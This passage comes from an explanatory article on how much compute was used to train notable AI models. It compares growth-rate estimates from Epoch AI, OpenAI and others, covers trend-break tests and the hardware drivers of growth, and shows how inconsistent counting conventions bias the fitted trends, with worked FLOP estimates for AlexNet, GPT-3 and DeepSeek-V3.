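| Epoch AI, 2024 | 333 notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× | 5.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top 10 | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× | 5.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top 10, without two AlphaGo models | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× | 5.8 |
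| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI, later list | 428 notable models | 2010–Sept 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3–5.2× | 5.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top 5 language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× | 5.2 |

Epoch AI gives two growth rates on the same page, 4.4× a year in the heading above its list of 428 models and 4.7× in the regression below it.

### The same years give nearly the same rate

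Sevilla and colleagues also calculated the doubling time in their own data for the period OpenAI covered, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero, another DeepMind game-playing program, in December 2017. Compute for their 31 models from those years doubled every 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months is well within that interval, so the two datasets are consistent for the years they share.

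For the 62 models released between AlphaZero and February 2022, the doubling time was 4.5 months. A single line fitted to both periods gives 5.7 months, longer than for either period alone, because the two separate lines don't meet. The line for 2012–2017 ends at about 10^21 FLOP, but the line for 2017–2022 starts at about 5×10^19, 20 times lower. The single line is flatter because it includes that drop.

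Sevilla and colleagues favor the explanation that companies began training a separate class of very large models in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. The training compute of ordinary models kept doubling at about the same rate, every 4.5 months before AlphaZero and every 4.2 months after it. The large-scale models started two to three orders of magnitude higher, but their compute doubled only about every 10 months. OpenAI's trend began with ordinary models and ended with large-scale ones, so it counted the jump between the two groups as steady growth.

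This account fits the data, but the researchers were not confident in it. They first picked the large-scale models by eye, then set a threshold that reproduced their choice, at 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of similar date. The threshold matters little, since lowering it to 0.54 enlarges the group from 20 models to 32 but lengthens the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The small sample is a bigger problem, because it leaves an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months for the doubling time, which corresponds to growth of between nearly 3× and about 1.6× a year.

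They also suggested reasons why large models might have grown more slowly: the chip shortage of 2020–2022, the difficulty of spreading one run over many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies never disclosed. They cite cost estimates of about $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar (a program that plays the video game StarCraft II) in 2019, and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, which are consistent with a budget limit.

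Lyzhov's much slower rate depends on the same early flagship models. In that analysis, GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, from two and a half years earlier. Growth looks slower when the trend starts at an unusually large model and faster when it ends at one.

A single uncertain estimate could have changed Lyzhov's conclusion. Lyzhov put AlphaStar at 2.0×10^23 FLOP. A reader pointed to an earlier calculation of 2.4×10^24, which would have roughly continued the trend. That calculation assumed that 600 agents trained in parallel, whereas Lyzhov counted 12. Another reader corrected Lyzhov's figure to 6×10^22 because Lyzhov had confused Google's chips with the boards that hold them. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40. Epoch AI's list gives 1.1×10^23.

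Lyzhov was still right that growth had fallen far behind OpenAI's rate. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months from AlexNet onward, it would have reached about 5×10^26 FLOP by spring 2021, which is the estimated total for Grok 4, released four years later.

### AlphaGo as an outlier

Estimates of recent growth still depend on whether they include two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis left them out and found that training compute for the top 10 models had grown 4.2× a year since 2018. Including them lowered the rate to 3.3×, with an interval of 2.8–4.1×.

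A single line fitted from 2010 to 2024 has a slope of 5.3× a year with or without the AlphaGo models. They date from 2017, near the middle of that range, where an unusually high point has little effect on the slope. But when the line can bend around 2018, they lie right at the bend, so they steepen the part before it and flatten the part after it.

Epoch AI excluded the two models because most of their compute went to simulating games, which makes them unlike most modern systems. The exclusion is reasonable for anyone interested in language models, but it raises the estimate of recent growth by a quarter.

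AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master are no longer outliers in at least one version of the data. Epoch AI's list to September 2025 gives 6.5×10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4×10^20 for AlphaGo Master. OpenAI's figure of a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero implies about 1.4×10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, more than 200 times Epoch AI's figure. The list includes no explanation for the difference, but leaving out the compute used for self-play games would lower the estimate by roughly this factor.

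With the lower figure, the increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero shrinks from 300,000-fold to about 1,400-fold. The doubling time between them rises from 3.3 months to 5.8, close to Epoch AI's rate for notable models. However, the list doesn't treat such cases consistently. It puts the 2016 architecture search at 2.2×10^21 FLOP, about what OpenAI calculated for training all 12,800 candidate networks, even though Epoch AI's stated rule would exclude the search.

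### Record-setters and the top 10

Forecasters care most about the largest models, but Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting a line only to models that set a new record, because a few expensive projects can dominate such a sample.

One very large model can also keep others out of a sample of record-setting models for years. Excluding the two AlphaGo models raised the number of record-setting models between 2016 and 2022 from seven to nine, shortened the estimated doubling time from 8.5 months to 7.5, and increased the variance explained by the fitted line from 66% to 93%. With the AlphaGo models included, the interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months, too wide to be of much use.

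Records also rise when a dataset gains more models. Suppose typical compute never changes and models scatter around it with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The largest of 10 models will then lie about 1.5 orders of magnitude above the average, and the largest of 100 about 2.5, so going from 10 to 100 models raises the expected record about tenfold.

Lohn used a looser rule, keeping every model with at least 10% of the previous record's compute. This gives a larger sample than records alone, but a single outlier can still exclude many later models. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis describes Lohn's sample as models "within 10%" of the record, which, read literally, would be a much stricter rule. If the record is 10^23 FLOP, Lohn's rule includes a model at 10^22 FLOP, while the stricter rule would require at least 9×10^22 FLOP.

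Epoch AI now defines the frontier by a model's rank at release, rather than by its distance above the average. On the same data up to May 2024, the older definition gives growth of 3.7× a year (3.4–4.0×), while the top 10 at release gives 5.3×. A threshold that moves with the average tends to grow at about the average's rate, which was 4.1× a year. The top 10 includes only the highest values, which pulled away from the rest by about 0.11 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly 40-fold over the whole period. Some of that gap could come from the growing number of models in the database, because the highest values in a sample tend to rise as the sample grows.

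The exact cutoff matters much less than the type of definition. Growth was between 5.15× and 5.44× a year for every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20.

### Testing for a change of slope

A trend line with a bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. With C for compute and t for time, the bent line is

log C = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t*).

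The slope is b before the break date t* and b + c after it. A third version also lets the line jump up or down at the break.

To decide whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters, Epoch AI and Lohn used the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of models and L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. A lower BIC is better. A difference of Δ between two lines corresponds to odds of very roughly e^(Δ/2) to one in favour of the line with the lower BIC.

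Lohn found a difference of 32 in favour of a bend. Epoch AI ran the test on several samples and repeated it on 1,000 random resamples of each. A negative difference in the table favours the bend.

| Sample | BIC difference | Resamples favouring a bend | Growth after the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | +6.2 | 42% | 5.6× |
| Top 10, with AlphaGo | −37.9 | 100% | 3.3× |
| Top 10, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | −20.9 | 100% | 4.2× |
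| Notable language models since June 2017 | +10.5 | 23% | 6.5× |
| Top 10 language models since June 2017 | −14.9 | 98% | 5.0× |

There is strong evidence of a slowdown for the largest models, but none for notable models as a whole. For notable models, the interval for growth after the break runs from 3.9× to more than 100,000× a year. It is this wide because some resamples put the break so late that the last segment covered only a few months, and so few points can produce almost any slope.

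Without the AlphaGo models, the odds in favour of a break in the top-10 trend are about 35,000 to one, but that is probably too high. The formula treats each model as independent evidence, even though developers respond to one another and whether a model makes the top 10 depends on earlier models. Epoch AI also chose the break date that minimised the BIC, which raises the odds. Resampling helps with this second problem because it repeats the search for a date each time.

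The date and size of the slowdown are much less certain than its existence. Without the AlphaGo models, the interval for the date of the break runs from October 2016 to August 2019. If the fitted line can jump at the break as well as change slope, growth after the break is 4.8× a year without the AlphaGo models and 4.4× with them. Across the four versions of the fit, recent growth ranges from 3.3× to 4.8× a year.

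Different tests can also lead to different conclusions. For Google DeepMind's largest models, a trend with a break and a jump was clearly better than a straight line by the BIC. Epoch AI then tried cross-validation, fitting each line to nine tenths of the models and predicting the rest. The straight line had the smaller error, 1.37 against 1.50, and Epoch AI kept it.

Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early experiments used much less hardware than was available, so researchers could scale up quickly with small clusters of graphics chips once they saw that larger networks worked better. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain.

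### Why language models grew faster for a while

The 9.5× rate for notable language models includes a period of catching up, because in 2017 most of them used little compute compared with the largest image and game-playing systems. Epoch AI finds that compute growth among the top 10 language models slowed around June 2020, close to GPT-3's release, when they reached the frontier of the whole field. From then until May 2024, their training compute grew 5.0× a year, with an interval of 3.1–7.3×.

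The GPT series shows how fast the early growth was. The figures in Epoch AI's list imply these steps:

| Step | Increase in compute | Time between releases | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 106× | 8 months | Over 700× |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 163× | 15 months | 53× |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68× | 34 months | 4.5× |

Each new GPT generation took roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, but the time between releases about doubled at each step. Lohn cited these widening gaps as a sign of slowing growth. Epoch AI's fit to five flagship GPT models gives 10.9× a year, but with only five data points the estimate is imprecise, with an interval of 4.0–62.6×. Across all of OpenAI's largest models the rate is 5.3× a year, compared with 4.9× for Google DeepMind and 7.1× for Meta.

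Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute grew at fairly similar rates in language and vision between 2009 and 2022, doubling every 4.8 months for language and every 6.0 months for vision. For their 13 game-playing systems, they estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, but the uncertainty interval included declining compute, so the data don't establish any trend for games.

### Does growth of 5× a year still hold?

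In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still showed training compute for the top 5 language models growing 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. One way to check this rate is to project forward from GPT-3 (3.1×10^23 FLOP, May 2020) and compare the results with later models.

| Model and date | Estimated compute (FLOP) | At 4× a year | At 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 1.5×10^25 | 2.8×10^25 |
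| Grok 3, February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 2.2×10^26 | 6.2×10^26 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 2.1×10^26 | 2.2×10^26 | 6.5×10^26 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 3.7×10^26 | 1.2×10^27 |
| No larger run known, November 2026 | – | 2.3×10^27 | 9.8×10^27 |

The largest runs up to Grok 4 stay close to the 4× projection, with growth averaging 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. This doesn't refute a rate of 5× for the top 5, because GPT-3 was unusually large for a language model in 2020, so starting from it understates the trend. The estimates are also unsettled. Epoch AI has elsewhere put Grok 3 at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, and in mid-2025 its benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5 was only 6.4×10^25 FLOP.

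The public record does not show the trend continuing after Grok 4. Another sixteen months of growth at 5× a year would have produced a training run of about 4×10^27 FLOP by November 2026. If no developer has exceeded Grok 4's training compute, average growth since GPT-3 has been only about 3.1× a year. But developers may well have trained larger models without publishing enough to estimate their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025.

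The fitted trend may end around then, judging by the dashboard's own numbers. It reports a roughly 10,000-fold increase since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at 5× a year. If the line starts in January 2020, it would end in late 2025.

Hardware was probably not the obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running for 100 days at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, it could perform

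1.5×10^6 × 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6 s = 5.1×10^27 FLOP,

or about ten times Grok 4's total. The owner of a data centre may have other uses for it, though. xAI has agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

The estimate that training compute grew 5× a year is well supported for 2020 to mid-2025, though 4× is also plausible. For the period since then, the estimate is closer to a projection.

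### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 broke the pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute. Continuing that pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. But GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that developers could cut pretraining compute by roughly a factor of ten and get the same performance.

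In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses approximate costs, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched by one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind of post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but experiments on large models take more time and compute, and the company was under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

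OpenAI has disclosed neither total, so this argument depends on inference. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's cluster size and training time leave its compute uncertain by a factor of nearly five, but Epoch AI still considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more.

GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than GPT-4.5 when experiments are counted, even though its final training run was smaller. OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

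The measured growth rate also depends on whether the frontier is defined by compute or by performance. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. That is growth of at most 1.55× a year, compared with 5× for the models with the most compute. Defining the frontier by performance would therefore show a dramatic slowdown in the same data.

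Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase compute for the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining after eight months, and further growth would then require more total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, although a shortage of good training data or tasks could prevent this.

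### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

To find out what drives the growth, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of the training run and the speed of each chip, using top-10 models since 2018. The ranges in the table span the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Component | Growth per year | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
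| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The components multiply, so Epoch AI calculates each share from logarithms. For the number of chips, for example, it is

ln 1.69 / (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) = 0.41,

or 40% as the median of the resamples.

Multiplying the three rates gives 3.65× a year, below the 4.17× that Epoch AI measured for training compute directly. The rates differ because many models lack one or more of the figures, so each trend comes from a different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year, and the difference from 4.17× was not statistically significant.

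Rising utilization could also account for some of the growth. It rose about 1.1× a year in the 22 models with data, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small and the interval included no change. The breakdown is fairly stable under other choices. Using the top 5 raises the share due to more chips to 48%, and starting in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6× a year.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) provides a partial check from a different dataset. It finds that the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6×. In the data on training runs, more chips and faster chips together give a similar rate of 1.69 × 1.41 = 2.4× a year. The rest of the growth in training compute came from running the hardware for longer.

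Training runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. At 1.53× a year, a 100-day run would grow to 18 months in four years. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow to about 2.4× a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that developers could respond by building larger clusters or spreading a run over several data centres.

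Training costs have grown too, by a factor of 3.5 a year according to Epoch AI's dashboard. If compute grows 5× a year, each dollar buys about 1.43 times as much compute as the year before, close to the 1.49× annual improvement in chip performance per dollar since 2023.

### Growth per run and growth in chips sold

Epoch AI's dashboard also reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. This is half the rate for training compute, which measures the work done in one run, in FLOP. Chip sales instead add to the combined speed of the world's hardware, in FLOP/s, and much of that hardware runs finished models or does work unrelated to language models.

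The quantities are related as follows:

training compute = installed capacity × share used by the run × utilization × seconds

If the world's installed chip capacity triples in a year and training runs become 1.53 times as long, the largest run's compute grows by a factor of 3 × 1.53 ≈ 4.6, provided that utilization and the run's share of capacity stay the same. Training compute can therefore grow faster than chip capacity without taking a larger share of it, as long as runs keep getting longer.

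Several published rates describe hardware, and they are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter (Epoch AI's *AI scaling*) | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of all chips available (Epoch AI) | 3.3× | Since 2022 |
| Largest single data centre (Epoch AI) | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's total computing power (Epoch AI) | About 4× | 2024 and 2025 |

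Sales and installed capacity can grow at different rates. Suppose the world has one unit of capacity, buys two more this year, and increases its purchases 2.5-fold each year after that. Capacity goes from 1 to 3, then to 8 and then to 20.5, so its growth falls from 3× to 2.7× to 2.6× a year, while sales grow at a constant 2.5× a year.

The real market had a similar surge. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, then growth slowed to 2.5× a year. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but this change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

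A single training run still uses a very small part of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. In a year they could supply 140 billion H100-hours, enough for about 570 runs the size of Grok 4's, which took an estimated 246 million. Global capacity is less likely to limit a run than the size of the cluster a developer can assemble and how much of it the developer will divert from research and customers.

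The developers' total compute is closer to a limit. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's capacity triples, they will use more than 80% after five years. Their growth would then have to slow to the industry's rate, unless chip production sped up. Sustaining 4× annual growth would require capital spending to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

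The compute used in individual training runs doesn't always track a company's total capacity. OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, but GPT-5, which it released that year, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Conversely, a developer whose total compute has stopped growing can still train a larger model by giving one run more of its chips.

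## What goes wrong when runs counted differently are put on one chart?

Most charts of training compute combine figures that different people estimated in different ways. If every figure is off by the same factor, the fitted growth rate is unaffected, but an error that changes with date biases it by an amount that is easy to calculate.

### How much an error changes the slope

If tᵢ is a model's date, yᵢ is the logarithm of its compute and t̄ is the average date, the slope of a log-linear regression is

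slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄) · yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)².

Multiplying a compute figure by k adds log₁₀ k to its yᵢ. Because the formula is a weighted sum of the yᵢ, the slope fitted to the faulty data equals the true slope plus the slope of a line fitted to the errors alone. If all the figures are wrong by the same factor, the slope of the errors is zero and the fitted growth rate is correct.

Now suppose that models are spread evenly over T years and that a factor k affects only the later half. To get the slope of the errors, divide the top and bottom of the formula by the number of models:

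- The average of (tᵢ − t̄)² for dates spread evenly over T years is T²/12.
- Half the models have an error of log₁₀ k, and their dates are on average T/4 after the midpoint. The average of (tᵢ − t̄) times the error is therefore ½ × T/4 × log₁₀ k = T · log₁₀ k / 8.

Dividing the second result by the first gives the shift in the slope:

shift = 1.5 · log₁₀ k / T OOM per year.

For a factor of k = 2 and a chart covering T = 6 years, the shift is 1.5 × 0.301 / 6 = 0.075 OOM per year. If compute really grows 5× a year, or 0.699 OOM, the fitted slope is 0.774 OOM per year, or 5.9×. The table shows the results for other factors and for a 14-year chart.

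| Factor on the later half | Fitted growth over 6 years | Fitted growth over 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2× | 4.6× |
| 1 (no error) | 5.0× | 5.0× |
| 1.25 | 5.3× | 5.1× |
| 2 | 5.9× | 5.4× |
| 10 | 8.9× | 6.4× |

The same error shifts the slope less on a longer chart, so trends fitted to a few recent years are the most vulnerable. If the factor k applies only after a fraction f of the period T, the slope shifts by 6f(1 − f) · log₁₀ k / T, which is largest when the change comes halfway. An error that grows steadily from 1 to k over the whole period shifts the slope by log₁₀ k / T, two thirds as much as a sudden change halfway.

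One bad figure can also change the slope of the trend line if the sample is small. If n models are evenly spaced over T years, overstating the last one's compute by a factor of k raises the slope of log₁₀ compute by about 6 · log₁₀ k / (nT). With 30 models over six years, overstating the newest one 18-fold would raise a true growth rate of 5× per year to 5.5×. With 300 models, the rate would rise only to about 5.05×.

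*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) gives a real example of a nearly constant error. The study estimated GPU-hours for 100 models in two ways and fitted a line to the logarithms of the results. The slope was 1.0, with a standard error of 0.01, and the intercept was 1.3. If the logarithms are natural, the first method gave about 3.7 times as many hours as the second, for small and large models alike. Either method alone would therefore show nearly the same growth rate. But a six-year chart that used the lower estimates for the first half and the higher ones for the second would make a true growth rate of 5× a year look like 6.9×.

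### Random errors do much less damage

If each figure is as likely to be too high as too low, whatever its date, the errors have no slope on average. They add scatter, which widens the confidence interval. For evenly spread dates, the standard error of the slope is

σ · √12 / (T · √n),

where σ is the typical distance of a model from the line, in OOM.

In Epoch AI's 2024 fit to the top 10 models by compute at release, excluding the two AlphaGo outliers, the mean squared error was 0.53, so the models scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of about 0.73 orders of magnitude (OOM). With 100 models scattered that much over six years and a true growth rate of 5× per year, the 90% interval for the estimated rate would be about 4.3–5.9×. Adding a random error with a standard deviation of a factor of 2 (0.30 OOM) to each model's compute would widen that interval by only 8% on the logarithmic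 scale. For notable models, which scatter by about 1.8 OOM, the same error would widen it by little more than 1%.

Doubling only the later half of the figures for the same 100 models is much worse. The fitted rate is then 5.9×, with an interval of 5.1–7.0× that excludes the true rate. More data would make this worse, because the interval would shrink around the wrong value.

Published intervals usually account for random errors at most. For theirs, Sevilla and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of their data and multiplied each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, the range of disagreement they had found between the two main estimation methods. The random numbers didn't depend on a model's date, so the procedure couldn't reveal a gradual change in how compute was counted. Epoch AI assumes that the estimates are unbiased in its regression on 428 notable models.

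Random errors don't bias the slope if they are only in the quantity on the vertical axis. Errors in the horizontal quantity can. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) added random noise to models' parameter counts, one of the inputs from which a scaling law predicts loss. This widened the intervals and also lowered the fitted exponent for model size. In a chart of compute over time, the horizontal axis shows release dates, which are usually known to within days or months.

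### Which conventions drift with date?

The table lists changes in the field that can turn a simple mistake into a false trend.

| What has changed | Mistake | Effect on recent figures | Fitted growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early vision papers gave multiply-adds, later language papers gave FLOP | Copying both unchanged | Twice as high relative to early ones | Too fast |
| More models are mixtures of experts | Using total parameters | Too high | Too fast |
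| Chips train in shorter number formats | Assuming the old format's peak speed | Too low | Too slow |
| Chips train in shorter number formats | Using the new peak with the old utilization | Too high | Too fast |
| Reinforcement learning takes more compute | Counting only pretraining | Too low | Too slow |
| Contexts are longer | Leaving out attention | Too low | Too slow |
| Leading developers disclose less | Dropping models without figures | The largest are missing | Too slow |

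The largest error for a single model usually comes from mixtures of experts. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) showed early on that total size is a poor predictor of their compute. These models had many more parameters than ordinary ones but took far fewer operations. Google's GShard, for example, needed about 45 times fewer processor-years than GPT-3.

An error that affects only some models can still change the trend a lot. Suppose a third of the models in the later half of a six-year chart are mixtures of experts, and the compiler overstates the compute of each one 18-fold by using total parameters. The average error in that half is log₁₀ 18 / 3 = 0.42 OOM. True growth of 5× a year would then look like 6.4×.

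The number format matters mostly when compute is estimated from chip time. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) reports that each of the two 16-bit formats was used in half of new models by about its third year and became the default within five. If 8-bit training follows that pattern, it could be standard by around 2028. Epoch AI could identify the format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and the rest include many recent high-profile ones. The first models trained in a new format also tend to be large, often around or above the 90th percentile of compute for their year. Analysts who assume the older format when a developer discloses nothing will therefore tend to underestimate the compute of the largest recent runs.

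Using the newest format's peak speed can cause the opposite error, because real training rarely speeds up as much as the rated speed. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GB200 chips and measured 1.33 times the 16-bit throughput with 8-bit numbers, and 1.59 times with 4-bit numbers in all but the last four layers. The rated speeds for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers are two and four times the 16-bit speed. If an analyst changed the peak speed but kept the 16-bit run's utilization, the compute estimate would be 1.5 times the true value for the 8-bit run and 2.5 times for the 4-bit run.

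Leaving out reinforcement learning has the greatest effect on the newest models. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-R1 at 4.0×10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek-V3, the model it builds on, at 3.4×10^24. Counting only the base model's compute would understate R1's total by 15%, and the error would be larger for models that use proportionally more reinforcement learning. A chart that includes self-play for the Go programs of 2016 and 2017 but leaves out the compute language models use to generate answers during training would understate growth even more.

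The effect of lower disclosure on the trend line depends on how the compiler handles missing compute figures. Leaving out closed models removes many of the largest recent runs and flattens the line. Filling the gaps with estimates from benchmark scores may steepen it, because these estimates tend to be too high for models with better algorithms. In its analysis of Chinese and other models, Epoch AI estimated compute for 11 important models this way and found that they hardly changed the results. But that dataset had 2,233 models, and 11 uncertain points could matter far more in a smaller sample of frontier models.

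Changes in utilization probably matter less, because Epoch AI measured only a small upward trend. Assuming a fixed utilization of 33% or 40% for every year would slightly understate growth, and only among models whose compute was estimated from chip time.

The selection of models can also vary across years. Sevilla and colleagues point out that adding less-cited papers evenly across the decades would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But obscure papers from recent years are much easier to find than those from the 1970s, so a larger dataset would gain mostly recent small models. Sevilla and colleagues therefore expected it to show slightly slower growth before 2010.

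Several of these errors can appear in one chart and partly cancel out, so a plausible growth rate is not evidence that the figures are comparable. A dataset with fixed rules, such as Epoch AI's, avoids the errors from mixing units or counting unused experts. It can still be affected as developers disclose less and change what they include in a training run.

### AlexNet, GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 on one footing

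Three well-documented models from different periods show what a consistent comparison involves. The main figures below all count each multiplication and each addition as one FLOP, whatever the number format. They cover the forward and backward passes of the final training run, count only active parameters, and exclude repeated calculations. For the two language models, they also exclude the attention computation not counted in 6ND.

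**AlexNet (2012).** OpenAI counted the operations from 0.75×10^9 multiply-adds per image:

1.2×10^6 images × 90 epochs × 0.75×10^9 × 2 × 3 = 4.9×10^17 FLOP

OpenAI's figure is 4.7×10^17 FLOP, probably because it rounded the inputs only for publication, and Epoch AI lists the same figure. The estimate from chip time is 5.0×10^17 FLOP, and five to six days of training gives a range of 4.5×10^17 to 5.4×10^17, which includes the operation count.

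OpenAI published both a chip-time estimate and an operation count for four other systems. By its own totals, the estimate was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the count. Five pairs can't rule out a drift, but the differences look more like random error than a consistent bias.

One of the four, a 2014 translation system called Seq2Seq, also shows how an entry can change with what is counted as one run. OpenAI gave the total as 7.3×10^18 FLOP, although its printed inputs multiply to 1.1×10^19. Epoch AI lists 5.6×10^19, five times the product of those inputs, probably because the system's best results came from combining five separately trained networks. OpenAI's chart did not account for such ensembles.

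**GPT-3 (2020).** *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

6 × 1.746×10^11 × 3×10^11 = 3.1×10^23 FLOP

At the V100's rated 16-bit speed and the 25% utilization that Epoch AI's guide gives for GPT-3, training GPT-3 would take about 2.8 million chip-hours. This figure is calculated from the operation count, so it isn't an independent check on it, but it is useful to compare with DeepSeek-V3's.

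**DeepSeek-V3 (2024).** This model from the Chinese company DeepSeek is a mixture of experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13 = 3.3×10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters to estimate its training compute would give 6.0×10^25 FLOP. The model would then appear to have taken more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, when it actually took less than a tenth as much.

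### Checking DeepSeek-V3 against its chip-hours

Pretraining took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 9.59×10^9 chip-seconds. DeepSeek's utilization figures imply a peak of 989×10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, the same as for the H100. At an assumed utilization of 40%, the chips would have performed

9.59×10^9 s × 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 3.8×10^24 FLOP,

15% more than the operation count.

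DeepSeek mostly trained the model in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the rated speed of 16-bit. Combining the 8-bit speed with 40% utilization would give 7.6×10^24 FLOP, 2.3 times the operation count. DeepSeek measures utilization against the 16-bit peak, so a percentage from its reports has to be multiplied by that peak.

DeepSeek has also published enough to explain most of the 15% gap. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the training compute as about 250×10^9 FLOP per token, while the factor of 6 gives 222×10^9. The difference is about the size of the attention term. The paper reports a throughput of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. It gives the speed per chip as 385×10^12 FLOP/s if the attention count includes only earlier tokens, or 432×10^12 if it covers the whole attention matrix. Dividing these speeds by the number of tokens per chip per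 second gives 250×10^9 and 280×10^9 FLOP per token.

The table shows the total for each way of counting, and the utilization it implies if the chip-hours are right.

| What the count includes | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters only | 2.22×10^11 | 3.3×10^24 | 35% |
| Also attention to earlier tokens | 2.50×10^11 | 3.7×10^24 | 39% |
| Also the unused half of the attention matrix | 2.80×10^11 | 4.1×10^24 | 44% |
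| All parameters, by mistake | 4.03×10^12 | 6.0×10^25 | 628% |

The first three rows are all plausible, so you can't tell from the chip-hours which convention an author used. The last row is impossible, because the chips would have to run at six times their rated speed. Even against the 8-bit peak, utilization would be over 300%.

The reported throughput also supports the chip-hours. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54.25 days, and 2,048 chips running that long add up to 2.67 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's figures for tokens, chips and hours are therefore consistent with each other, but this check doesn't test the count of FLOP per token, on which the speed and utilization figures depend.

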